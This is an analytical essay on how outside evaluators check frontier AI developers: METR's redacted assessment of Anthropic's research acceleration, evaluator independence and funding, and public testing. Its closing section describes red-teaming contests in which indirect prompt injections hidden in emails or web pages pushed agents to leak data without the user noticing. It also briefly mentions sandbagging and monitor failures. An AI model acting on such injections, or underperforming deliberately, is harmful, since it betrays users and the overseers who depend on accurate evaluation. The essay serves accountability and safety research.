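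METR wanted to know how fast Anthropic was improving its models in October 2026 compared with the period from March 2024 to October 2025. Its main measure was Anthropic's version of Epoch AI's Capabilities Index. METR fitted one rate of growth to the scores up to October 2025 and another to the scores since then. The acceleration is the second rate divided by the first, so if the index had been rising by 10 points a year, an acceleration of 1.9 would mean that it was now rising by 19 points a year.

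| Estimate | Pace compared with the earlier period |
|---|---|
| Main analysis of Anthropic's models | 1.9 times (95% confidence interval 1.5 to 2.8) |
| Other reasonable ways to do the analysis | 1.1 to 2.9 times |
| Models from all developers | 1.4 times |
| METR's overall judgment | About 2 times, though 1.3 or 3 would not be surprising |

The confidence interval understates the uncertainty because it covers only the error in each model's score. It leaves out the choice of which models to include and the assumption about how hard the questions in each benchmark are. That assumption matters when models have already answered most of the questions, because the harder the remaining ones are, the more a model must improve to go from 90 to 95 per cent. With different assumptions about difficulty, METR's estimate ranged from almost no acceleration to nearly a tripling, and most of the alternatives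 fitted the data about equally well.

METR offered two explanations for the lower figure across all developers. The index may have understated Anthropic's earlier models, which would make the later rise look too steep. Or Anthropic may tune its models less closely to benchmarks than its competitors do. A slow stretch at Anthropic before late 2025 could also have exaggerated the change.

Not everyone on METR's team agreed with the headline judgment. It also applies only to well-specified tasks, where a computer or a person can easily grade the result. AP (2026) left out that qualification when it summarised the finding by saying that Anthropic was developing its AI systems around twice as quickly as a year earlier.

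METR guessed, with substantial uncertainty, that AI accounted for about 80 per cent of the acceleration. If the pace at which Anthropic improves its models has doubled, AI would have added about 0.8 times the old pace and other causes 0.2, so without AI's contribution the pace would be about 1.2 times the old one. METR was confident that faster growth in training compute was not the cause. It thought that factors other than AI had probably played a large part in late 2025, and one researcher said hiring was probably the biggest of these.

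Employees gave a much larger figure for their own work, saying in informal Slack polls that the best internal model made them about 12 times faster on average. METR treated this as very loose evidence. The two figures can both be right. Suppose half the time needed to produce a better model goes on tasks that AI makes 12 times faster, and the other half goes on waiting for training runs that AI doesn't speed up. The process then takes 0.5/12 + 0.5 = 0.54 of the original time, an overall speed-up by a factor of only 1.85.

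METR's access also revealed a difference between Anthropic's public and private accounts. A public report in August described a significant speed-up from AI, "but not yet by a factor of 2", as Brinsa recounts. In the private version, Anthropic's best guess was slightly under two. The company thought this was more likely an overestimate than an underestimate, but still found it plausible that the true figure was above two. METR calculated from the private numbers that the speed-up was 1.97 by one of Anthropic's own indicators. METR suggested that "roughly two" would have been more informative than "less than two".

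The public statement may well have been accurate, but it suggested a bigger gap between the estimate and two than the private report supported. People outside the company know this only because an outsider could read both versions. Anthropic had the right to redact this comparison, so its publication also counts in the company's favour.

Anthropic's control extended to the scope of the work. METR had planned to check how the company divided its computing power between making models more capable and making them safer. Anthropic dropped the check midway through, before METR had reached a conclusion. Amodei had described embedded evaluators as the way to verify promises to slow down, and the division of computing power is one of the more obvious things such a promise might cover.

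### A conclusion without its evidence

Anthropic redacted a majority of the evidence METR found most informative. According to Bot Mutiny, the missing material included key intermediate measures, estimates of algorithmic progress, and details of bottlenecks and forecasts. METR acknowledged that the public has to rely on its judgment more than is ideal.

A reader can still learn from a bare conclusion, but how much depends on how far the reader trusts METR. Suppose the reader initially gives a 30 per cent chance that Anthropic has sped up by at least half. If METR would report "about twice" in 80 per cent of cases where that is true and 20 per cent of cases where it isn't, the report should raise the reader's estimate to 63 per cent. If METR's judgment is only slightly better than chance, at 60 and 40 per cent, the estimate should rise only to 39 per cent. Readers have to rely on METR's reputation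 unless other experts can see the evidence and judge which pair of rates is closer to the truth.

The redactions matter more because METR wrote that much of the redacted material had several plausible interpretations, and that both its own researchers and Anthropic's were very uncertain about it. Evidence like that benefits most from being read by more people. METR's team disagreed among themselves, and a reader can't tell whether those who dissented had noticed something in the redacted material or preferred a different analysis of the public part.

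METR's May review of an Anthropic risk report was easier to judge because METR (2026) relied on its own test results and the public record. Readers who doubted METR could look at much the same evidence.

Six weeks before the acceleration assessment appeared, Cotra, who works at METR but was writing in a personal capacity, had argued that readers should have to trust an evaluator's honesty but not its judgment on difficult scientific questions. She thought the investigation of the Hugging Face break-in came fairly close to meeting this standard. The investigators withheld their prompts and code, but she believed a careful reader could interpret the findings about as well as she could. The acceleration assessment did much worse by her standard, even though METR had far more time inside the company.

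Cotra also thinks that published evidence lets outsiders judge the evaluators' work. If a report gives only its verdict, a careless investigation can look the same as a careful one. A company would find it harder to get away with hiring a sympathetic assessor if every report had to show its reasoning.

### Reasons to withhold

Anthropic said its redactions were "aimed at removing confidential information that could accelerate other AI developers". Sam McCandlish, a co-founder of Anthropic who oversees its scaling policy, accepted that the redactions made METR's work harder to check. Brinsa reports that he defended them on the grounds that the information had commercial value and would help competitors speed up their research.

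The argument for withholding some findings is partly about safety. People who worry that AI research is moving too fast have reason to hesitate before publishing a list of what speeds it up. Some information is more directly dangerous, such as the exact prompts that got a model to give useful help with a pathogen, and few people want assessors to publish those. Security is also a concern, since attackers have targeted METR itself.

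Redaction rights probably also give evaluators more access. A company would show an evaluator less if everything it showed might be published, and the evaluator's conclusions would then rest on worse information. Without these rights, METR might never have read the private risk report.

The company decides what to redact, and it can have both commercial and safety reasons for removing the same details. These reasons are especially hard to separate when the finding concerns research acceleration. The faster a company's research is moving, the more its competitors could learn from the details, and the stronger its reason to redact them. The public is therefore likely to see less of the evidence as the findings become more alarming.

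Evidence about safeguards is different. Cotra points out that companies face social and legal barriers to sharing detailed information privately with competitors, so they learn from one another mainly through published work. If one company publishes how its monitors failed, another can fix the same weakness. The company should repair its monitor before publishing, because describing an unfixed weakness helps attackers, but this is a reason to delay publication more than to keep the failure secret permanently.

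Even for research speed, a company could often publish its rate of progress without revealing its methods. A competitor would learn much less from a statement that algorithmic progress has doubled than from a description of the algorithms. This won't always work, because METR cautions that some of the redacted material is difficult even to describe without giving it away. But companies can evidently publish some measures of their progress when they choose to. In November, OpenAI released data on how well its successive models predict text, which Mowshowitz called an excellent sign.

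### Partial remedies

METR's right to disclose that Anthropic had redacted something was valuable. Without it, readers would have seen a confident estimate with some supporting benchmarks and not known that most of the important evidence was missing. METR could also publish a table showing which important evidence it could and couldn't discuss. Apollo calls such permissions "meta-transparency" rights and treats them as an essential part of its agreement with OpenAI.

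The assessor still has to decide which removals are worth mentioning. Companies had some interesting supporting details removed from METR's *Frontier Risk Report (February to March 2026)*, and METR didn't add a warning about them to its summary of the redactions. METR said that its decisions about what was relevant were subjective, and that its need for good working relationships with companies had influenced the process, including its decision to offer participants a "silent exit option". If a company can withdraw unannounced, readers of the report can't tell whether one with worse results did so. Bot Mutiny reports a similar worry about the Anthropic assessment, where METR noted that its willingness to criticise redactions could affect its future access.

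Transluce will also give its unredacted findings to the OpenAI Foundation's Safety and Security Committee, which can halt the release of a model. This comes closer to the bank examiner's position than anything else in the agreement. But the committee's members are directors of the foundation that controls OpenAI, and they may lack the expertise to notice a flaw in Transluce's analysis. Outside scientists, who might notice one, will have only the redacted version.

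Staufer, Yang and colleagues found in *Audit Cards* (2025) that most evaluation reports left out important context, such as the assessors' backgrounds, conflicts of interest and access. They proposed audit cards, which would record in a standard form who the auditors are, what they examined, which methods they used, what resources and access they had, what protected the process from interference, and who could review the result. Transluce similarly plans to document its working conditions under the AI Evaluator Forum's AEF-1 standard.

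A card for METR's assessment would have put three scattered facts in one place: that the team worked from records and interviews, that Anthropic dropped the check on computing power, and that the company could redact any non-public information. A journalist on a short deadline might have found that useful. Standard cards would also make it easier to compare assessments of different companies, but readers still couldn't tell from a card whether METR had interpreted the redacted evidence correctly.

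A second assessor could help with that by reading the same evidence under the same secrecy terms, without seeing the first assessor's conclusion, and publishing only its own estimate and its confidence in it. If the two disagreed widely, readers would know not to rely on either, though agreement would not prove them right, particularly if they had similar training. In its letter, the Forum asks companies to let evaluators report how their conclusions differ. OpenAI has given its four assessors mostly different questions, so their reports will do little to check one another.

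## Independence: who pays, who chooses and who has worked where

When a company can redact the evidence behind an assessment, readers have to trust the assessor. That trust depends partly on the assessor's independence, and an assessor can be free of a developer in one way but tied to it in another. The main ties are money, selection by the developer, the hope of being invited back, past and future jobs, friendships and marriages, and donors or beliefs shared by many assessors.

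METR, which evaluates Anthropic's models, takes no cash from developers, but some of its staff are close to people who work for them. Accenture, a consultancy that also evaluates for Anthropic, comes from outside the AI safety world, but in December 2025 it formed a joint business group with Anthropic and planned to train about 30,000 Accenture staff on Claude. Anthropic says that evaluators shouldn't hold equity in the company they evaluate or depend on it financially or operationally. Accenture, with annual revenue of about $70 billion, probably meets that standard. It would find it harder to meet the AI Evaluator Forum's condition that evaluators have no other significant business with the company. Financial auditors face a similar rule in America, where the law since the Enron scandal has barred them from selling most kinds of consulting to the public companies they audit.

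### Pollution auditors in Gujarat

The best experimental evidence on whether such arrangements matter comes from Indian factories. In 1996 the High Court of Gujarat set up a scheme that required highly polluting plants to choose and pay an auditor to check their emissions each year. *Truth-telling by Third-party Auditors and the Response of Polluting Firms* (2013), by Esther Duflo, Michael Greenstone, Rohini Pande and Nicholas Ryan, reports a two-year experiment that changed these rules for a randomly chosen half of 473 plants.

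For those plants, the researchers assigned auditors at random and paid them a fixed fee from a central pool, set high enough to cover the cost of proper measurements. Independent engineers then repeated a random fifth of the readings. In the second year, the auditors' pay also depended on their accuracy.

Under the old rules, auditors reported that 7 per cent of plants exceeded the limit for particulates (fine soot and dust). The engineers found that 59 per cent did. Many of the auditors' readings fell just below the limit. Under the new rules, auditors were 80 per cent less likely to falsely report a plant as compliant. The plants then cut their pollution by an average of 0.21 standard deviations. Most of the reduction came from the dirtiest plants, which faced the heaviest penalties.

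Some audit firms in Gujarat worked under both sets of rules at once. They reported more truthfully at plants where the researchers had assigned them, but kept reporting falsely at plants that had hired them. Who hires AI assessors could therefore affect their reports even if the assessors are honest and care about safety, as is often said in their defence and may well be true.

The researchers made all the changes together, so the trial can't show how much each one contributed. A central pool might achieve little if the companies still picked their auditors. Almost none of these conditions currently apply to AI assessors.

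| Condition in the trial | AI assessors in late 2026 |
|---|---|
| Random assignment | Developers choose their assessors and agree the questions with them |
| Fixed fee from a central pool | No pool; donors pay for much of the work, and developers for some |
| Independent engineers repeat a fifth of the readings | Nobody routinely repeats the work, and redactions often prevent it |
| Pay that depends on accuracy | None |
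| A legal limit to measure against | Thresholds written mostly by the developers |
| A regulator that punishes violations | The European Commission; little elsewhere |

The spot checks would be the hardest to copy. A second engineer can repeat a measurement at the same chimney, but no instrument measures the chance that a model would sabotage its developer. An accrediting body could come closest by sending assessors models with planted flaws, without warning, and publishing how often each assessor caught them.

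The size of the effect in Gujarat probably doesn't apply to AI assessors either. Many of the auditors there invented readings, and nobody has shown that any AI assessor has done the same. AI assessors also have reputations that matter to their donors, and some took up the work because they fear the technology. If the way they are paid and chosen biases their findings, the bias is more likely to appear in what they choose to examine and how they word a borderline conclusion, where it would be harder to catch than a false reading.

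### When bond issuers began to pay

Credit ratings offer evidence on the effect of who pays, separate from other influences, among professionals who weren't fabricating results. Investors once paid for bond ratings. In 1970 the rating agency Moody's began charging the companies that issued the bonds, and its rival Standard & Poor's did the same for corporate bonds in 1974. John Jiang, Mary Harris Stanford and Yuan Xie compared the two agencies' ratings of the same bonds in *Does It Matter Who Pays for Bond Ratings?* (2012). While only Moody's charged issuers, its ratings were higher than those of Standard & Poor's. After Standard & Poor's also began charging issuers, its ratings rose and the gap disappeared.

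The increase occurred only for bonds where the conflict of interest was greatest, because the agency could expect larger fees or the issuer's credit was weaker. A general change in the economy or in the agency's methods is hard to reconcile with that pattern. The study doesn't establish which set of ratings was more accurate, since investors may have preferred an agency that was too harsh. It does suggest that payment can modestly shift expert judgement without any fraud.

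### Being chosen, and being asked back

A developer can benefit from choosing its assessor even if the assessor is honest. Suppose half of all competent assessors would call a borderline model safe. A developer that picks one at random has a 50 per cent chance of a favourable answer. If it instead chooses from five assessors who judge independently, and knows how each tends to judge, the chance that it can pick one who would call the model safe is 1 − 0.5⁵, or about 97 per cent. That assessor reports a sincere opinion, but the public doesn't learn what the other four would have concluded.

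Brundage and colleagues recommend standard terms of engagement to prevent developers from shopping for lenient assessors. There is no evidence that OpenAI or Anthropic did this, and METR has published findings that were awkward for Anthropic. But a developer can choose a demanding assessor and give it an easy question. OpenAI and Anthropic have both kept some control over the scope of assessments, which may matter as much as the choice of assessor.

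Dependence on future access is harder to see, because it involves no payment and need not be recorded. Most of METR's evaluation reports come from partnerships with OpenAI or Anthropic, so a quarrel with either would end a large part of this work. METR has acknowledged that its need for good relations with companies influenced some of its disclosure decisions.

A long contract would help protect an assessor's independence. If a developer had to provide access for two years and could end it early only for a breach of security, an assessor could publish a bad finding in the third month without risking its access for the rest of the term. Gyges similarly argues that Anthropic could at least have signed a legal agreement that gave a real auditor enforceable powers. The assessor would still want the contract renewed, as auditors of company accounts do.

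### The case against METR

In *Is METR A Meaningful Check On Anthropic?*, Gyges concludes that it is not. Much of the evidence comes from METR's own disclosures that some of its staff have strong social ties to employees of AI companies, and that it works from a shared research centre that hosts some of those employees. Gyges argues that under the rules for financial auditors, METR would probably have to recuse itself from evaluating Anthropic altogether. An accountant who had lived with or dated the people under audit would normally have a conflict of interest, as would one whose managers had that kind of history with the client's managers.

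METR's investigation of the Hugging Face break-in raised a similar question about OpenAI. Curi (2026) reported in *Inside the scramble for trusted AI cops* that one of the lead investigators is married to Paul Christiano, who recently joined the board of OpenAI's non-profit foundation. A METR spokesperson said that Christiano joined after the investigation had ended, but the statement doesn't establish whether talks about the post had begun earlier. Nothing public suggests that the marriage affected the findings. Curi also reported that an Anthropic employee had recently left to work at METR, and that some White House officials and AI executives consider the established evaluators too close to the top companies.

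METR says it takes no funding from frontier developers. According to Bot Mutiny, METR took no payment for its assessment of Anthropic's research but used free tokens, mostly for data analysis. Gyges replies that tokens are the main thing the companies sell, and that METR's supply is worth millions of dollars. Free tokens differ somewhat from cash, because METR can't spend them on salaries and Gyges does not suspect METR of reselling them. An assessor also needs tokens to test a model, and buying them would send its donors' money to the developer. But free tokens reduce an assessor's research costs only while the developer keeps supplying them, so they make the assessor more dependent on future access.

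Gyges also traces METR's donations. Coefficient Giving, formerly Open Philanthropy, is a large funder of AI safety work whose main donors have invested in Anthropic. It funded the Alignment Research Center, from which METR split off. Holden Karnofsky, its former chief executive, now works at Anthropic and is married to Anthropic's president, Daniela Amodei. METR seems to have mostly cut its direct tie to Coefficient, but it recently received $10 million from a Coefficient-funded programme at the RAND Corporation, a research institute. Gyges suspects that everyone understood the money would go to METR, but admits to having no proof.

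METR has told the press that it has about 35 employees, and only some of them evaluate models, while Anthropic employs thousands. Even a perfectly independent team of six couldn't watch a company of that size, although it could investigate a few well-chosen questions.

Gyges's evidence is enough to refute the comparison with bank supervisors, whose agencies don't depend on the bank for anything. It doesn't show that any of METR's findings are wrong. METR has criticised Anthropic's risk reports and the wording of one of its public statements, which an assessor that wanted only to please the company would not have done. But readers can't see anything METR softened or decided not to pursue, and those are the choices that friendship and dependence are most likely to affect.

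METR asks its staff, in a policy that Bak-Coleman quotes, to write down the full details of a conflict of interest and consider whether a reasonable person outside METR would have "materially less trust in the assessment" after reading them. The test is sensible, but people inside METR decide what the reasonable outsider would think. Gyges suggests that METR pay an accounting firm to review its conflicts and publish the result. The review would cost little compared with the access it might help to justify, and METR's critics would have to respond to specific facts.

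### Shared donors and shared beliefs

A tie shared by many assessors is more damaging than a tie affecting only one, because a second opinion no longer helps. Transluce, which is assessing OpenAI, has published unusually exact figures on its funding. According to its *Independence and Transparency Policy*, 32 per cent of its 2025 revenue came from the personal holdings of Anthropic employees and 6 per cent from those of OpenAI employees. All of this money came as unrestricted donations, and no developer gave money as a company.

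Employees of Anthropic, OpenAI's closest competitor, therefore provided 32 per cent of Transluce's income. If these donors still hold Anthropic shares, they might gain from a harsh report on OpenAI and lose money from one on Anthropic, which might also lead them to stop funding Transluce. The policy requires Transluce to disclose such funding alongside its results, but it counts donors as developer employees only if they worked for a developer when they gave. The 32 per cent therefore wouldn't include someone who left Anthropic last year with a large holding of its shares.

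Bak-Coleman asks how people would react if the companies were BP and Shell, and a charity funded by oil investors stood between them and the evaluators. He expects the reply that some of the billionaires have moved their shares into charitable vehicles. This removes the prospect of personal gain, but if the charity keeps the shares, its grant budget still rises and falls with the developer's value.

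Beliefs can bias assessors in the other direction. Evaluators who think AI may cause human extinction have a reason to find and publicise danger, and may give less attention to more ordinary harms. Yet *Why AI Evaluation Regimes Are Bad*, an essay by someone who also fears extinction, places METR, Apollo Research and the British institute in the same social cluster and argues that their work has ended up helping the companies.

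A bias towards alarm and a bias in favour of the companies won't reliably cancel out. An assessor could overstate the danger from AI in general and still be too generous about how a company they know well handles it.

### AEF-1 and its gaps

The AI Evaluator Forum has tried to define independence as a list of conditions readers can check. In December 2025 it published AEF-1, a standard and checklist for third-party evaluations. Transluce founded and chairs the Forum, according to Transluce's *Governance* page. METR used the checklist in its Frontier Risk Report, and the Forum also lists Transluce and SecureBio among early adopters.

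AEF-1 requires that the developer had no organisational or financial control over the evaluator. The evaluator must publish and follow a conflict-of-interest policy, and disclose the conflicts relevant to each evaluation, including equity stakes. The checklist also covers whether any of the evaluator's staff also work for the developer or its direct competitors. An evaluator that fills it in honestly gives readers much more information about its independence than most assessment reports do.

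The word "simultaneously" in the standard is the target of the sharpest criticism by Bak-Coleman (2026), in *Manufacturing Independence in AI Evaluation Pt. 2*. Someone who left the developer last month, or has a job offer from it, can truthfully answer no. Scientific journals normally ask about recent years, and *PNAS* uses 48 months. Bak-Coleman gives three examples:

- One of the evaluators in METR's assessment of Anthropic was in talks with Anthropic about a job.
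- A contributor to METR's Frontier Risk Report, which covered OpenAI, had recently left OpenAI.
- A co-author of a Transluce report that evaluated GPT-4o had earlier consulted for OpenAI and contributed to that model's system card.

The first is the most serious, because a person hoping for an offer has something to lose while the work is still going on. But Bak-Coleman's source for it is METR's own assessment, which disclosed the talks even though the checklist's answer about employment was "No". There was no rule about what should happen next, such as taking the person off the project. The lack of one matters more here because Anthropic's redactions left readers relying on the team's judgement.

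Another gap is that AEF-1 bars the developer under evaluation from controlling the assessor but doesn't expressly bar a rival from doing so. Anthropic invested in Goodfire in April 2025, and in November 2026 OpenAI chose Goodfire as one of its embedded assessors. If Anthropic still has the stake, AEF-1 would require Goodfire to disclose it but wouldn't stop Goodfire from doing the work. Nothing public indicates that Anthropic has any control over Goodfire. Bak-Coleman points to the rule that American heart associations use for their clinical guidelines, under which experts with ties to a competing drug's maker may join the discussion but not vote on the affected recommendations.

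Bak-Coleman also argues that AEF-1 is too lenient about relatives and colleagues, can't deal with future access, and lets donors have undisclosed stakes in AI companies. He gives the example of an invented evaluator who gives his shares in a developer to his sister, takes money from their father's charity, and accepts a job from the sister during the evaluation. He writes that no specific item on the checklist would catch any of this. The general duty to disclose relevant conflicts might catch it if the evaluator were candid, but a checklist is supposed to help even when evaluators are not candid.

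The Forum has so far replied informally. After Bak-Coleman's first essay, people involved in the project pointed him to AEF-1, which prompted his second essay, published on 3 December. The Forum does not seem to have answered that essay publicly in the two days since. It did concede in its September open letter that conditions like these need to become more standardised and enforced, and that "far more work will be necessary".

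Evaluators could adopt some of the fixes immediately. Adding past jobs and current talks to the checklist would take only a few lines. Excluding everyone with such ties would be much harder, because few people outside the companies know how to test a frontier model. Brundage and colleagues recommend cooling-off periods for moves in both directions. Several of them work for METR, Apollo or Transluce and would be subject to the rule themselves. If the period applied only to evaluations of a former or future employer, evaluators could still test other companies' models.

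### OpenAI and FrontierMath

When evaluators disclose a tie to a developer too late, it can lead to a dispute, as happened with the mathematics benchmark FrontierMath. Epoch AI launched the benchmark in November 2024 with several hundred original problems by more than 60 mathematicians. The leading models of the time solved fewer than 2 per cent. On 20 December OpenAI announced that its new o3 model had solved about 25 per cent. Around the same time, Epoch added an acknowledgement of OpenAI's support to its paper.

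It then emerged that OpenAI had commissioned 300 of the problems, owned them, and could see most of the problems and solutions. Its contract had prevented Epoch from saying so until around the o3 launch. Many of the mathematicians hadn't known who was paying, and some said they might not have taken part if they had. Tamay Besiroglu of Epoch accepted that the institute should have been more open with them. He said OpenAI had agreed verbally not to train on the problems.

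The funding, the access and the secrecy were separate problems. OpenAI funded a difficult test that might not have existed otherwise, and other developers' models could take it too. OpenAI's access gave it an advantage over those developers even if it never trained on the answers, because it could study the kind of problem its models would face. Since the funding and access were kept secret, readers could not take them into account, and contributors could not decide whether they minded.

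Epoch's remedy was a holdout set of about 50 problems whose solutions OpenAI would not see. If a model had learnt the other answers, it should do worse on the holdout. With so few problems, this catches only gross cheating. For a model that solves 25 per cent of problems, the standard error is about 6 percentage points on 50 problems and about 3 on 250, so the two scores would have to differ by about 13 points before chance became an unlikely explanation.

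When Epoch tested the public version of o3 in April 2025, the model solved about 10 per cent of the problems. OpenAI's December test had used a different version of the model and more computing power, and Epoch's set of problems had since changed, so the new result did not prove the first score false, although some people thought it did. Readers might have accepted those explanations more readily if the evaluator had had no tie to OpenAI. Epoch now states OpenAI's ownership and access on the benchmark's page.

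### Who else could pay

If developers shouldn't pay the assessors they choose, someone else has to, and every alternative brings a conflict of its own.

| Source of money | Who would choose the assessor | Main conflict |
|---|---|---|
| Pooled fees from developers | The fund's managers | Developers may control the fund, or leave it |
| Government | Officials | Political pressure on findings and appointments |
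| Insurers | The insurer | They want the developer's business, and their losses have a ceiling |
| Philanthropy | Usually the developer, since it still grants access | Donors with shares in AI companies, or strong views about AI |

At the lowest price that Brundage and colleagues estimate for an AAL-2 audit, auditing each of the six companies in the White House accord once a year would cost about $6 million in total, which is small for the industry. Control over the money is the harder problem. Tech Policy Press' *A Plan to Fund Independent Assessments of General Purpose AI* proposes a common fund because philanthropy is unpredictable and too small. It suggests that the Frontier Model Forum convene the founding members and provide the first money. The Forum belongs to the developers, so if it managed the fund, no single company could reward its own assessor, but the companies as a group could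 still favor lenient ones.

The Federation of American Scientists' *We Need An Independent AI Evaluation Clearinghouse (IAIEC)* (2026) comes closest to the Gujarat design. A federal clearinghouse would accredit auditors, collect fees from the industry and assign an auditor to each audit. But the fee is optional, so a developer that expected a bad result could stay out. The proposal also relies on federal oversight, though it warns that recent Supreme Court decisions expose agencies to more partisan influence. That risk is practical, since the White House is reportedly moving officials out of the government's own testing centre. Assigning auditors at random would reduce the risk somewhat, because officials who can't choose a company's auditor have fewer ways to favour the company.

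Random assignment also needs enough qualified assessors. If only two organisations can test for a given risk, choosing between them at random changes little. Accreditation could increase their number, but someone would have to set the requirements. The EU has begun work on this, and the European Commission's *Requirements for qualified independent external evaluators of General-Purpose AI models* presents the results of a workshop on the question.

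Insurers have a direct reason to want accurate findings, because they pay when things go wrong. This reason is weak for catastrophic risk. Suppose a model has a one-in-a-thousand chance each year of causing $100 billion of harm, and the developer's policy pays out at most $1 billion. The expected harm is $100 million a year, but the insurer's expected loss is only $1 million, so it would spend no more than that to prevent the harm. Insurance suits frequent, moderate losses much better, such as those from an agent that deletes a customer's files. Insurers can also have ties to evaluators. Rajiv Dattani, a co-founder of the Artificial Intelligence Underwriting Company, is a former chief operating officer of METR and, according to Bak-Coleman, sits on its board.

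Philanthropic funding already works without a law, which is why so much current assessment depends on it. A donor with no shares in any developer would improve on the present mix, as would several donors with different views. But donations alone can't fix how assessors are selected or whether they get access in future, since the developer still decides whom to let in. Fixing both would probably require a law obliging developers to admit an assessor that someone else had chosen.

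## Scrutiny by outsiders without a contract

Many outsiders scrutinize models without asking developers for special access. They test models that anyone can use, reread the reports that developers publish, enter public contests to make models fail, and report the flaws they find. A developer can't choose these people, narrow their questions or redact their findings, but it can close their accounts.

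### Testing models after release

METR used only public access for its 2025 tests of Chinese models, which its *Evaluation reports* labels "No company involvement". In *DeepSeek-V3 Evaluation Results* (2025), METR reports testing DeepSeek's V3 model on another company's servers and finding no significant evidence of autonomous abilities beyond those of existing models. Three weeks later, its *DeepSeek-R1 Evaluation Results* (2025) put R1 only slightly ahead of V3, at about the level of the best models of September 2024.

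In June METR compared six models from DeepSeek and Qwen, the model family of the Chinese company Alibaba. Each model attempted 131 tasks eight times each. The strongest, an updated DeepSeek-R1, had a time horizon (the length of task it completes half the time) of 31 minutes, with a confidence interval of 13 to 64 minutes. OpenAI's o3, released six weeks earlier, reached 92 minutes. METR concluded that DeepSeek's mid-2025 models were about level with the frontier models of late 2024. That estimate is useful to governments tracking how far behind these models are, and METR could publish it without DeepSeek's approval.

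METR spent only about one working day per model on elicitation, so a longer effort might have produced longer time horizons. Its method also could not rule out deliberate underperformance. But METR could have kept testing, because outsiders can return to a public model for months, whereas a contracted assessor often has to stop when the model is released.

These tests used little of what open weights allow. A researcher who downloads the weights can read the model's activations, train away its refusals and rerun the same copy years later. *A Safe Harbor for AI Evaluation and Red Teaming* (Longpre, Kapoor and colleagues, 2024) describes how much harder this work is on closed models. The developer may change or retire the model partway through a study. When a closed system refuses a question about a pathogen, the researcher often can't tell whether the model refused, a filter caught the question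 or the website cut off the answer. A researcher running an open model on their own computer avoids these problems and has no account to lose. But the weights don't reveal the training data or the developer's internal test results, and a finding about an open model may not hold for a closed one.

### Rereading what developers publish

Developers usually release a report on their safety tests along with a new model, and outsiders can check the report's reasoning without access to the model. STREAM, a 2025 standard, is a checklist for reports on tests of models' chemical and biological knowledge. Its items include how many questions a test had, how people scored on it and how the testers tried to draw out the model's full abilities.

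Reed, McCaslin and Righetti (2025), in *What do model reports say about their ChemBio benchmark evaluations?*, applied it to the reports on OpenAI's o3, Anthropic's Claude 4 and Google DeepMind's Gemini 2.5 Pro. They chose these reports partly because they were among the most detailed available. For 16 of the 23 criteria, at least one report met the criterion at least partly, but no company came close to meeting 16 on a single test. Google DeepMind met at most 5 of 19 applicable criteria on any test, and Anthropic at most 11 of 23. None of the three companies gave an example question, a full account of its elicitation or a concrete statement of which results would have changed its conclusion.

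All three researchers had helped write STREAM, the standard they were judging the companies against. To limit bias, two of them scored most of the tests separately, and they sent their judgments to the companies for comment.

Some of the omissions changed what a reader would conclude. Google DeepMind compared Gemini 2.5 Pro only with earlier Gemini models. Reed and colleagues added published scores from human experts and found that the model beat the experts on three of six tests and was plausibly level with them on the other three. One of these comparisons unfairly favors the model, because the experts took a harder version of the test.

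OpenAI tested o3 on an easier version of the Virology Capabilities Test, in which each question had a single right answer. Both o3 and the older o1 scored 59 per cent, which suggested no improvement. On the harder version that the test's makers recommend, o3 scored 44 per cent and o1 scored 35 per cent. That recommendation appeared after OpenAI's report, so the company could not have followed it, but it could have warned readers that the easier version might hide progress.

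Critics of the companies' 2025 reports argued that the published results mostly did not support their safety claims. OpenAI wrote that its models were "on the cusp of being able to meaningfully help novices" create known biological threats. Yet o3 already matched or beat experts on three of the four biology tests OpenAI reported, and the company did not explain what score would have indicated that the model could give novices such help.

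The critics also found signs of weak elicitation. On part of a test of AI research skills, Anthropic got a score of 0.21 from a version of Claude that had scored 0.51 in METR's testing. Anthropic said the two scores were not directly comparable but did not explain why. Google DeepMind first reported a score of about 0.15 on its test of AI research, then raised it to about 0.72 after counting several attempts instead of one.

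A weak argument can still have a true conclusion. The companies could reasonably have said that a model that beats experts on written questions may be a poor guide for a novice at a laboratory bench. Outsiders can point to the missing step in a report's argument, but usually only the developer has the evidence to supply it. These criticisms also concern reports from early 2025, and Reed and colleagues had the impression that such reports had become more detailed over time.

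### What outsiders cover and developers leave out

Outsiders study AI's social impacts as well as catastrophic risk. *Who Evaluates AI's Social Impacts?* (Reuel, Ghosh and colleagues, 2025) compares 186 release-time reports by developers with 183 later sources, most of them entirely by third parties. It covers seven topics, including bias, privacy, environmental cost and the working conditions of people who label data and moderate content. The researchers scored each evaluation for detail, from 0 (none) to 3 (enough to understand it properly). Developers' reporting averaged 0.72 and third parties' averaged 2.62.

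The comparison somewhat favors the outside studies. A developer's report got a zero for every topic it left out, whereas the researchers found most of the outside studies by searching for those same topics. The scores also measure how fully an evaluation was described, so a study with a bad method can still score well.

The outside work was uneven too. These are the figures for models from North American developers:

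| Topic | Outside evaluations | Average detail |
|---|---|---|
| Sensitive content, such as hate speech | 798 | 2.8 |
| Bias and stereotypes | 267 | 2.8 |
| Unequal performance between groups | 227 | 3.0 |
| Financial cost | 100 | 1.0 |
| Privacy | 88 | 2.5 |
| Environmental cost | 86 | 2.5 |
| Data and moderation labour | 0 | none |

Outsiders evaluated the most where they could work from a model's answers. Nobody can learn from a chatbot's replies how many people labelled its training data or what they earned, and only 12 per cent of developers' reports mentioned this labour. Outsiders can estimate environmental impact, but they need some facts from the developer, such as how much computing power was used.

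Developers' reporting on bias and the environment has declined. Meta described its bias tests in detail for Llama 2 but mentioned them only vaguely for Llama 4. One industry employee told Reuel and colleagues that the environment had become "a touchy subject", so companies reported nothing. Another said that companies often ran evaluations only if they helped to sell the product, affected business metrics or were legally required. There were few interviews, but they fit the pattern in the reports. More outside evaluators would not supply the missing facts, because those are in the companies' own records.

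### Contests to make models fail

Red-teaming means attacking a system to find its weaknesses. In March and April 2025 the security company Gray Swan ran a public red-teaming contest with the UK's AI Security Institute. Entrants attacked AI agents, which are models that can use tools such as email or a shopping site. The models' names were hidden, and entrants tried to make them break their stated rules, for example by disclosing another patient's medical records. Automated judges scored the attempts, and staff from the British and American government institutes heard appeals.

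*How Vulnerable Are AI Agents to Indirect Prompt Injections?* (Dziemian, Lin and colleagues, 2026) describes a second contest that Gray Swan held late in 2025. Entrants could attack only through material that the agent read, such as an email or web page, and they usually had to keep the user from noticing.

| | Spring 2025 | Late 2025 |
|---|---|---|
| Entrants | Almost 2,000 | 464 |
| Models | 22 | 13 |
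| Prize money | $171,800 | $40,000 |
| Attempts | About 1.8 million | About 272,000 |
| Successful attacks | Over 62,000 | 8,648 |
| Successes per attempt | 3.4% | 3.2% |

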